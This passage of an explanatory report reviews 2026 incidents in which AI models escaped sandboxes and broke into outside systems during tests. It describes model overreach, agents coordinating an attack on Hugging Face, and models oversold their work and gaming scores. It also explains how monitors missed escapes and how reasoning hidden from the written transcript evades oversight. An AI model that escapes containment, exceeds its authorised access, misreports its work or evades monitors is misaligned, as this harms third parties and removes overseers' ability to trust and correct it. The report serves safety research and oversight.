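| Model | Average biased-reasoning score (1 is best) |
|---|---|
| Models from Claude Sonnet 4 to Claude Opus 4.8 | About 4.5 to 5.9 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | About 2.4 |
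| Claude Mythos 5 | About 4.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | About 1.7 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | About 1.6 |

The long-run trend was downward, which Anthropic attributes to other changes in training. However, the error, measured as distance from a perfect score of 1, roughly doubled between Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, then fell by about four fifths in Mythos 5.1. The drift factor in the numerical model was therefore about 2 for the first step and 0.2 for the second. These values are rough. The scale does not measure harm, and the researchers chose the 12 scenarios because they brought out biased reasoning in Mythos 5 and other models. But the jump shows that drift can be favourable on average and still include a bad generation, which may be the one a developer releases.

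### Searching 481 million transcripts

Anthropic's first search used AI agents to look for signs of internet access in about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests. It missed a set of transcripts in which the model had access. Staff found these transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. The set included the Opus 4.6 incident from January.

The company then searched about 481 million transcripts from training and testing. An initial scan looked for public web addresses and similar traces, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts it flagged. This second search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe or worse. It is a clear example of oversight that depends on AI labour, since people would have needed about 1.5 million hours to read the flagged transcripts at ten minutes each.

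The scan looked only for internet access, so its reassuring result does not rule out models that deceive users or damage files offline. The reviewer belonged to the same model family as most of the models it reviewed, and Mythos 5's repeated claims that everything was simulated could have persuaded it too. It did recognise the four known incidents, which is evidence against this, but it could not be tested on incidents nobody knew about.

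The seven-month delay in noticing the Opus 4.6 incident, from January to August, is also troubling. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. At that pace, several generations could pass in seven months.

A safeguard can also lapse without anyone noticing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) notes that Anthropic had disclosed a previously overlooked eleven-month gap in a classifier related to chemical and biological weapons.

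### Which monitors would have caught the break-ins

Anthropic ran several of its monitors on the transcripts of the first three incidents. None of them had been active during the tests.

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Research model | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New monitors that block sandbox escapes | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Classifiers that block hacking requests | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Claude Code classifier that blocks dangerous actions | Caught (66% of actions) | Mostly missed (7%) | Caught (55%) |
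| Monitor that reads actions and reasoning afterwards | Missed (about 1%) | Caught | Caught (about 50%) |

The second row is less impressive than it looks because those classifiers react to hacking of any kind. They would have blocked the legitimate exercises too, so Anthropic does not use them in such tests. The first row is more relevant, but Anthropic built those monitors after discovering the incidents.

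The last monitor missed the worst case because Mythos 5's reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. When the researchers showed it only the actions and their results, it flagged about 50% of actions. In the research model's case, the reasoning helped the monitor, which would probably have missed the incident if the model had not identified and described the harm. Running the monitor both with and without the reasoning would therefore work better, although it would produce more false alarms.

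This is close to a shared error, because Claude Opus 4.8, the monitor, accepted a mistaken argument from a more capable model. It does not prove that the two models had the same underlying bias, since a persuasive argument might also have misled a human or an unrelated model.

### What the new tests found

Anthropic has since added re-creations of the incidents to its standard pre-release tests. In the first, the model works on a realistic simulated internet and is given a hacking exercise that it cannot solve within bounds. Severely harmful actions in this test include faking an identity and breaking into a third party's system. In the second, the model is given a coding task that it cannot complete without testing the limits of its sandbox or breaking out of it.

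| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempted sandbox escape |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic emphasises the large improvement since Mythos 5 on both tests. But on the hacking exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 acted harmfully more often than the older Opus 4.6 and 4.7. The difference is only about ten percentage points, and Anthropic warns against giving much weight to the exact ranking of models because the ranking depends on how the automated auditor runs the scenarios.

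The two tests also rank the models differently, so a single score for recklessness would hide the difference. Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave its sandbox more often than any other model but was fairly restrained in the hacking exercise. (Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the model most likely to attempt an escape, which its own chart contradicts.)

In every run where Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1 did something severely harmful, the model had first correctly stated that the environment was simulated. Evaluation awareness may therefore have made these models behave worse rather than better, so it is hard to tell whether the rate of such behaviour would be higher or lower in real use. The auditor was also trying to provoke harmful behaviour, and Anthropic does not know how often similar conditions arise in practice.

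In November 2026 Anthropic released another test, Siren. Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* reports that Anthropic's researchers deliberately weakened 26 sandboxes and left useful logins, files or imitation web services outside them. The models had routine maintenance tasks, some of which they could not finish from inside the sandbox. Mythos 5 misused what it found in 25.8% of scenarios and Mythos 5.1 in 12.7%. Mythos 5.2 and the three models of the 5.5 series did so in between 0.6% and 1.6%.

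The four newest models still looked or tried to look outside the sandbox in 21% to 32% of scenarios. They mentioned that they might be in a test in 43% to 67% of scenarios, compared with 29% and 36% for the two older models. The researchers do not know whether this suspicion or better training explains the newer models' restraint. Even if all the misuse had happened in scenarios where a model mentioned no suspicion, the misuse rate in those scenarios would have been below 5%. Stated suspicion therefore seems unlikely to explain most of the fall in misuse, though unstated suspicion might. As Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) points out, the rates do not estimate how often such misuse happens in everyday work.

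Escapes also fell by 68% to 96% when the researchers described the sandbox and gave the models six rules, including one to stop and report when a task required access they lacked. Mythos 5 still left its sandbox in nearly a quarter of scenarios.

### OpenAI's cases

OpenAI's long-horizon model similarly behaved in ways that its tests had not shown, so the company paused access to it. The break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, was more serious. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unsanctioned board, and 700 of the agents joined the attack. They appear to have been trying to learn how the program that scored their test worked.

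METR investigated at OpenAI for six days without payment and found that 7% of the transcripts it examined were spoofed. The finding matters well beyond this incident because most audits, monitors and searches depend on accurate transcripts. In October, METR argued that developers should treat the tools that record AI behaviour as security-critical infrastructure.

Anthropic found no coordination between agents in its own four incidents, which all involved models working alone. It later tested its models on a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack that included notes from other agents explaining what to do. None of its released models carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to cheat on tasks did in 38% of runs. This difference is further evidence that correcting reward hacking can prevent other faults, although the simulation's exploits were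 deliberately easy and the real attack involved hundreds of agents.

In one case, OpenAI's tests caught a problem before release. Reuters reported in September 2026 that the company had shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests showed that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. By then, OpenAI knew from the Hugging Face attack to test for this.

The AI Incident Database's *Claude Mythos 5* page lists reported cases of Anthropic and OpenAI agents taking unsanctioned actions on the live internet during cyber tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. Anthropic plans to assess its own model's role separately.

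### Pauses, barriers and outside reviews

When their tests proved inadequate, the developers' quickest response was to halt evaluations or training. Anthropic halted all its cyber evaluations on the first day of its review. OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August, Axios reported that month. In September it also paused training of its latest models and, according to the Associated Press, said it would resume only when confident in its additional safeguards.

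A pause gives people time to investigate, but it does not create a test for an unknown fault. Physical and technical barriers can help even without such a test. Anthropic now has monitors that stop a training or evaluation run when a model probes its sandbox or unexpectedly reaches the internet. They can do this before anyone knows whether the cause was recklessness, biased reasoning or something nobody has named. They do not protect against faults in permitted work, such as subtly bad research.

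Developers have also limited who can use a model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, to give defenders time to secure their systems against hackers. Thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces his statement in full. Restricting access this way does not protect against faults that appear in the developer's own tests, where the 2026 break-ins took place.

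Anthropic also publishes arguments about the risk that remains. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) is in effect a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The report argues separately about known misalignment, unknown misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and unknown misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. It considers severe pervasive misalignment very unlikely, partly because of Anthropic's experience with earlier models. The break-ins fit the context-dependent kind better, and the report acknowledges that some misalignment of this kind may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects.

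Experience with earlier models is weak support if a successor can suddenly get worse along a dimension that nobody tracks, as Mythos 5 did. The report lists such sudden changes with scale among its limitations. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic also accepts that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers think. The company raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in its report, before it had found the fourth incident.

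In early 2026, staff from METR, an outside reviewer, spent three weeks testing Anthropic's internal monitoring for weaknesses. A joint team from METR and Redwood Research later did the same at OpenAI, and METR reported new vulnerabilities at both companies. A developer that relied only on its own tests, or on tests by its own models, might have missed these vulnerabilities.

Reviewers' access has varied. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes its authors' work for METR as relatively lightweight because it relied solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. METR had much more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found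 most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement that the full evidence was commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

METR is also investigating the four break-ins. Its agreement with Anthropic lets it see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and speak to staff, who may share confidential information. The initial term is eight weeks, and the two can extend it. METR's list of updates contained no report on the break-ins as of 23 November 2026, but the list also omits the Hugging Face investigation, so this is only weak evidence that METR had not published one. Until an independent account appears, the detailed explanation of the incidents comes almost entirely from Anthropic, whose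 models caused them.

In September, Amodei urged the industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and US President Donald Trump disagreed. METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before. A slowdown would help oversight only if developers spent the extra time looking for faults.

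In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. It also thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

### Disputes over the cause and the response

A configuration mistake in the test environment made the incidents possible, but what the models did depended heavily on their training. In the same simulated exercise, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of runs and Sonnet 5 in 12%, a difference that a faulty environment cannot explain. Some observers still place most of the blame on the environment. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* calls the incidents a problem in the evaluation supply chain, since all four took place in one partner's exercises.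 Anthropic agrees that proper isolation would have prevented them.

Anthropic itself initially favoured the milder explanation. Nathan Calvin, who investigates AI companies' conduct on safety, criticised it for telling Congress in a letter that the incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration. The company later retreated from that position. Amodei replied to Calvin that the company could have handled the matter better, but said that its costly safety decisions far outweighed the items on Calvin's list. The first explanation of an incident can affect what a developer measures next. If Anthropic had kept to its July account, it would have had good reason to secure its test environments but much less reason to build a test for biased reasoning.

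Calvin also objected that the current safety policy drops Anthropic's earlier commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally when it cannot show that the risks are under control. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility and argued that the company can raise industry standards more effectively from the frontier. Staying at the frontier could improve oversight across the industry if competitors copy Anthropic's safeguards, but it also leaves Anthropic under pressure to train the next model before it understands the last one.

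Other critics doubt that new tests and rules will be enough. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October 2026, the same week OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. In an explanation quoted in thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Robinson said that AI companies were not nearly careful enough and that the remedy had to include their culture as well as specific rules and laws. His concern about culture applies to unmeasured faults because somebody has to take an odd result seriously before there is a test or a rule for it.

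## Expert judgements on undetected errors and failing oversight methods

Staff can take every odd result seriously and still misjudge what it means. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that judging what results mean is a weak point of plans to hand alignment research to AI systems. All four work at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models.

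Their argument does not depend on sabotage, because it assumes that the AIs doing the research do not *scheme*, meaning they do not covertly and strategically pursue a hidden objective, although they may still cheat on a particular task. It also sets aside the case where the research finds no way to align the next model, because the developer would then know it had failed. The remaining danger is that the AIs help willingly and produce a large body of reassuring research, but the developer still ends up with a misaligned model.

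### How errors could survive review

In the plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine, agent N and the people working with it produce an *overall safety assessment* of agent N+1, an estimate of the probability that N+1 is not scheming. The estimate has to be calibrated as well as reassuring. If a developer assigns a 1% risk to each of a hundred models, about one of them should turn out to scheme. If N+1 will do research itself, the assessment also has to cover whether people will be able to judge that research.

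Developers can't safely test a powerful model in situations where it could do serious harm, so they study proxies such as honesty tests, probes, and models with planted faults. Someone then has to judge how well a good result on a proxy predicts the model's behaviour when the stakes are real.

Bowkis and colleagues call this a *hard-to-supervise fuzzy task*. A fuzzy task has no clear criteria for success, but many are easy to supervise. For example, people rarely misjudge whether a photograph shows a bus, even though nobody can write down exactly what makes it show one. On a hard-to-supervise task, people make systematic errors, so a second opinion may repeat the mistake. The paper's example is the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light waves. An experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 eventually corrected that belief. In alignment,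 deploying a misaligned model could be what exposes the mistake.

This step is less convincing for faults that first appear in a mild form. Claude Mythos Preview's recklessness and the 2026 break-ins both led Anthropic to build new tests, so trial and error worked in those cases, though not without harm. It would not work for a fault that first became visible as a catastrophe, and nobody knows how many serious faults are like that.

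Even when every study is sound, a developer can also go wrong by combining their results badly. Bowkis and colleagues imagine that agent N writes ten papers, each giving evidence that N+1 is not scheming, and all relying on the same theory of how models behave. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the developer initially thinks there is a 10% chance that N+1 is scheming, a model that isn't scheming always passes, and each study would miss a scheming model half the time. If the studies fail independently, the chance that all ten miss a scheming model is 1 in 1,024, so after ten passes the probability that N+1 is scheming falls to about 1 in 9,200. Now suppose there is also a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case all ten studies would miss a scheming model. The probability that N+1 is scheming then falls only to about 1 in 90, and a hundred more studies based on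 the same theory would barely lower it further.

People make both kinds of mistake too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect them to be harder to spot in AI research. Training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. AI systems also make mistakes that no reviewer would think to check for. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. Copies of one model share weights and training data, so their errors are probably more alike than those of separate human groups. A solution for superhuman AI might also depend on arguments that people cannot follow.

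Their last reason is the volume of AI research, which is already growing quickly. Inc. Russia reports on a letter from AISI's leadership to the British prime minister, published on 30 November 2026. According to the letter, the average OpenAI researcher now manages nearly six eight-hour days of agent work every day, up from about half a day at the start of the year. If agents produce more than people can check, companies will have to give the checking to other AI systems, and errors missed at that stage could affect later generations of AI. AISI's leaders admit in the letter that their forecasts are conjecture and that many of their statistics are the developers' own estimates.

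There is less direct evidence for undetected errors. Bowkis and colleagues cite system cards in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed in 29% of samples to have completed such a task. Testers caught these cases, so the figures show that models produce misleading work but not that it goes undetected in review. To study undetected errors, the paper suggests that one team hide errors in a collection of research papers while another team, with help from agents, looks for them. Researchers could also give agents problems whose solutions appeared after the agents' training data ends, so that the agents' answers can be checked against known ones.

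### New tests that add no coverage

Designing an evaluation for a new dimension involves the same kind of judgement. Even in routine automated auditing, an agent has to choose which behaviours to look for, how to build the setting and how to interpret the model's response. People still define most of the measures that agents try to improve, but Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to define their own eventually. They warn that a hidden flaw in such a measure would spread to all later research that optimises for it.

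Suppose 50 of 100 important dimensions have working tests and generation N adds tests for ten more. The developer will report coverage of 60%, but if four of the new tests do not work, real coverage is 56%.

This seemingly small gap can change the outcome in the numerical model. With a drift factor of 1.5, unmeasured error stays bounded only if the discovery rate is above one third. A developer that estimated its rate at 0.45 would feel fairly safe. If four in ten of its new tests did not work, the true rate would be 0.27, and existing unmeasured error would grow by about 10% a generation. A test that does not work may also be worse than no test, since staff who think someone has dealt with a dimension will probably stop looking for it.

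Flaws can also enter the tests gradually. Help Net Security describes how code and tests written by agents build up in a developer's codebase, where later agents use them as a reference and human reviewers use them to judge what looks normal. If the agents have consistent blind spots, these end up in the tests meant to catch them. Reviewers also read the agent's account of its work alongside the work, which makes their review less independent. These points come from the hazard analysis by Carlucci and colleagues, so they are plausible mechanisms that nobody has yet measured at a developer.

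### When two tests share a blind spot

If a test might be flawed, a second test can catch faults that the first one misses, unless both fail in the same cases. If each misses a certain fault 10% of the time and their misses are independent, both miss it in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of cases. If they miss exactly the same cases, both miss it 10% of the time, and the second test adds nothing.

Most pairs of tests probably fall somewhere in between. For two tests with the same miss rate, m, and a correlation, k, between their misses,

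chance that both miss = m² + k·m(1 − m)

With m = 0.1 and k = 0.5, this gives 0.01 + 0.045, or 5.5%. Even a modest correlation of 0.2 gives 2.8%, nearly three times the 1% for independent tests.

A developer could use planted faults to estimate the correlation between two tests' misses. If each test misses 100 of 1,000 planted faults, independent tests should both miss about ten of them, so 55 joint misses would imply a correlation of 0.5. That estimate applies only to faults like the planted ones, and the tests' misses may well overlap most on faults that nobody thought to plant.

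Some cases suggest that real AI overseers share errors with the models they check, but other explanations are possible. GPT-5 judged OpenAI's models leniently in the Petri pilot, which may only reflect different standards. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted Mythos 5's reasoning during the worst break-in, perhaps because the reasoning was persuasive. Having an unrelated model judge the same transcripts would help show whether shared errors were involved.

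In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Redwood Research's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, reports that having a separate copy of an AI review its work helped, especially in straightforward cases. But some write-ups misled the reviewer into thinking the AI had achieved something it had not, occasionally even when the reviewer had been told to look for exactly that kind of cheating. Runs in which the AI cheated also tended to look better than honest ones while achieving less.

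Greenblatt found that AI reviewers were much more likely to miss cheating when nobody had told them what kind to look for. Reviewers usually lack that guidance on an unmeasured dimension, which suggests that AI review is weakest there. However, he did not count cases, and a review by a copy of the same model cannot show whether an unrelated reviewer would have done better.

### Leike's case that alignment looks solvable

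Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, was more hopeful. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), he argued that alignment, though unsolved, looks increasingly solvable.

Earlier in 2025 he had been nervous enough to write an internal memo about it. Developers had greatly increased their use of reinforcement learning, and several of the resulting models cheated on coding tests or lied at high rates. Automated audit results then improved. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much better in September than the Claude 4 models had in May, and Claude Opus 4.5 did better still in November. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.5. The fixes were fairly simple. Anthropic added some training data and rewards aimed at *agentic misalignment*, in which a model working on its own takes harmful actions such as blackmail, and the rate fell to essentially zero.

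Leike considered whether the models had improved merely because they had learned to recognise audits. Anthropic found a training dataset that had made Opus 4.5 much more aware of being tested, and removed it. The final model was both less aware of tests and less misaligned, so he thinks evaluation awareness explains only a small part of the improvement.

He does not claim that this solves the problem of superhuman AI. He wrote that developers are still working "on easy mode", because people can read and understand what models produce. His team also made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025, despite spending much of the year on them. But his plan requires only a trusted model as capable as human researchers, who could still follow its work. If the model had poor judgement about which ideas were promising, it could try many, filter the results and replicate the most interesting ones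 several times.

Replication would remove chance errors, but not an error that every copy of the model makes. A commenter on the post raised this problem, arguing that science corrects itself because separate groups make different mistakes. Leike agreed that it was a worry. He expects a period in which people still evaluate the important results, when they could notice shared errors and instruct the agents to avoid them. This seems reasonable for errors that people can recognise, but Bowkis and colleagues are mainly concerned with errors that people can't recognise.

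Another commenter asked whether developers might be treating the symptoms of misalignment while subtler faults emerged. Leike conceded that a lot always goes unmeasured, and said he would be pretty sceptical if automated audits were the only evidence. But he pointed out that Anthropic also has fixed tests, interpretability tools, investigations by its researchers and millions of daily users.

How much these sources add depends on how independent they are. Fixed tests cover faults that people have already thought of, and those people often design the audits too. Interpretability tools can help when a model's behaviour is misleading, but someone usually has to choose what to look for. Daily use is probably the most independent source, because millions of people bring tasks that no tester would invent. But it comes after release, and it cannot reveal faults that users don't notice or that appear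 only in a developer's internal work.

OpenAI took a similar view in December 2026, according to РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ*. The company considers fixed tests, monitoring of real use and adversarial audits more convincing together than any of them alone, and said that fixed tests cover only known risks.

The events of 2026 fit both Leike's concession and his reply. Staff discovered Mythos Preview's recklessness by using it, and a search of transcripts uncovered the break-ins, so other evidence revealed what the audits had missed. But one of those incidents went unnoticed for seven months even though all these sources were available. The improvement he described was also uneven. Mythos 5's reasoning was more biased than its predecessor's, although later Claude models did better.

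### Greenblatt's doubts about current models

Greenblatt has a much less favourable view of current models. Working mostly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, he found that they oversold their work, played down problems and claimed to have finished when they clearly had not. If a human colleague did this, he would consider them pathologically dishonest, but he doesn't think the models intend sabotage. He suspects that they have learned to make their work look successful, because reinforcement learning on tasks that are hard to grade rewards work that merely looks good.

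Anthropic's system cards had led him to expect much better behaviour. He attributes part of the difference to his unusual tasks, which are very hard and often run for a long time without supervision, and part to Anthropic overfitting to its measurements and to its own experience of the models. He also suspects that commercial incentives play a role. If he is right about the measurements, they missed a dimension of behaviour in widely used models that a simple test might have revealed. When he asked a model whether it had completed all its instructions, the immediate answer was typically no.

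This is mainly one person's experience, though he says he also considered other users' impressions. He expects people doing ordinary programming with close supervision to see far less of the problem.

HotNews.ro's later report *Angajați ai celor mai mari companii de AI se tem că modelele* gives some support to Greenblatt's explanation. It summarises Axios interviews with more than 20 sources and says that Anthropic discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training in February 2026 after discovering unwanted behaviour. An internal review then found problems in more than 10% of the model's active training environments, including opportunities to cheat and badly configured tasks. This shows that flawed incentives were fairly common in training, but not that they caused the overselling Greenblatt describes.

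He also put the chance that the behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year at about 70%, and the chance that it would almost disappear at about 45%. But he thought similar misbehaviour was very likely to persist on tasks where even experts often disagree and checking an answer may be about as hard as producing it.

Fakti.bg's *Някои AI модели лъжат, за да постигнат по-високи резултати* reports figures from the security company Gray Swan that bear on the first part of this forecast. They show how often recent models gamed a score instead of doing the task. The rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, over 25 scenarios, and 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5, but 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The low rates are consistent with rapid improvement at some developers, and the high ones show that it was not universal. Both provide little evidence about tasks that are very hard to check,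 because Gray Swan could count only the gaming it could detect.

### Hubinger's doubts about future models

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, agrees with Leike that current models are fairly well aligned. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he argues that this is weak evidence about more capable models, because developers have so far faced only the easy versions of the problem. The misaligned tendencies they found were easy to recognise. Models wrote out their bad reasoning in plain text, and invented scenarios were enough to bring the behaviour out. People can keep trying fixes until one works if they can check the results, but they can no longer check once a system does things too complex for them to understand.

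Hubinger worries most about training models on long tasks in the real world, such as running a business for profit. This could reward a model for gathering resources and influence until it pursued such goals for their own sake. The model would then have a reason to behave well during training to preserve its goals, and training that rewards only results would not correct them. In early 2024 he put the chance of this being a catastrophic problem at 20–25%. It remains his main concern because developers had done little training of that kind. He has lowered his estimate for misalignment that arises from pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, from 5–10% to 1–5%.

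Hubinger sees interpretability as a way to keep getting feedback. A more capable model can act aligned more convincingly in a test, but it is not clearly better at doing so without thinking about the test. Evidence from the model's internals might therefore remain useful after its behaviour stops being informative. He also supports automating alignment research, but thinks people must keep working on the hardest problems themselves, partly because otherwise they could not tell how well the automated researchers were doing.

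The break-ins of 2026 do not fit his main worry very well, since the models stated their mistaken reasoning openly and Mythos 5 never tried to hide what it had done. The decline in how much Astra's written reasoning reveals is more relevant, because readable reasoning has helped make misalignment easy to recognise.

Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Leike, Hubinger and Greenblatt all expect trouble once models clearly surpass people. Greenblatt said that basic scalable oversight had worked better than he expected, but that a lot would start to break down with very superhuman models. Some others are less worried. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, assuming no further progress on alignment.

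### Old instruments that stop working

Coverage can shrink even while a developer adds good new tests, because an oversight method that works on one generation may fail on the next. *Loss of Oversight*, which Taylor and colleagues published with AISI in May 2026, identifies more than twenty ways current oversight could degrade. It draws on interviews with 25 experts from AI developers, government, non-profits and universities, a literature review, and the team's own analysis.

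In an informal introduction, Taylor writes that with present methods, overseers can usually catch a model that deliberately misbehaves, and can usually find a hidden goal if the model is aware of having it. But these successes depend on features of current AI systems that future systems may lack. Faults that the model is unaware of are usually much harder to find.

| Source of evidence | What oversight relies on now | How it could weaken |
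|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | Models reason in text that people can read | New designs reason in hidden internal states |
| Actions | Harmful actions are obviously incriminating | Harm becomes harder to recognise from actions alone |
| Tests | Models have limited ability to game them | Models recognise tests and change their behaviour |
| Memory and messages | Agents store and exchange information as text | Agents store it in less readable forms, or keep changing their weights during use |
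| Internal activations | People can interpret the concepts that models use | These concepts change during training or stop resembling human ones |
| Honesty training | Honesty learned in training carries over to real use | Models are honest only in situations like the training |

Taylor and colleagues rated the likelihood and severity of each kind of degradation. A "likely" rating means they see a 55–75% chance that the degradation will reach the stated severity before AI fully automates AI research. The highest severity rating means a source of evidence would lose much of its value with no clear replacement. They consider written reasoning the most informative source today, but under significant pressure. Gaming of tests already threatens the validity of some audits. Methods that examine a model's internals are the most obvious backstop, but the researchers do not consider them mature enough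 to make up for losses elsewhere.

The experts disagreed on several points that affect how much coverage would survive. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* reports that some expect designs with hidden reasoning to replace those that reason in text, which would remove one of the strongest current sources of evidence, while others doubt this shift will happen. They also disagreed about whether monitoring a model's actions, and blocking or reversing suspicious ones, could prevent harm without much evidence about the model's motives. If it could, unmeasured dimensions would be less dangerous. The experts were also divided on whether tests that tempt a model to misbehave provide meaningful evidence, and on whether honesty training would hold up in real use.

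Interviews are a good way to find such mechanisms and disagreements, especially when some of the experts work at AI developers and may know about unreleased systems. Interviews cannot show how often a method fails or how quickly it is getting worse. The count of more than twenty does not measure risk either, because one change, such as a move to hidden reasoning, could cause several kinds of degradation at once. Some caution is also warranted when the experts agree, because people who read the same papers and study the same models may make the same mistakes.

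The numerical model assumed that a measured dimension stays measured. Suppose instead that a share r of the measured dimensions lapses in each generation. If the number of dimensions grows by a factor c and the discovery rate is p, the unmeasured share settles at

u = (c − 1 + r) / (c − 1 + r + p)

With c = 1.1 and p = 0.5, the unmeasured share is about 17% if nothing lapses and about 38% if a fifth of the measured dimensions lapse each generation. With the same lapse rate but no new dimensions, about 29% would still be unmeasured, because each generation would spend part of its search on dimensions that had lapsed. Dimensions may also lapse in groups. If written reasoning stopped being informative, every dimension that developers measured only by reading it would lapse at once.

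AISI warns that some of this loss could go unnoticed, because developers do not routinely track many of the properties involved. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers state which properties their safety claims depend on and forecast whether those properties will last. They also recommend keeping the most informative and fragile sources of evidence out of training. Those sources can then serve as an independent check, if they are unlikely to fail for the same reasons as the sources used in training.

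AISI has since measured some of these properties in its tests of unreleased models. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of them are weakening, some faster than expected. This supports the forecast made in May, although AISI both made the forecast and chose what to track. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) notes that developers typically have one frontier AI agent monitor another by reviewing its actions and written reasoning, so losing either as evidence affects a very common safeguard.

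According to the Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing out any working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model managed only problems that would take about six minutes. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning can therefore miss much longer stretches of thought than before. Recent models were also better at following instructions to leave specified content out of their written reasoning, though they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words.

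In another test, models tried to leave a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of its runs, so undetected escapes made up roughly 16% of all its runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off.
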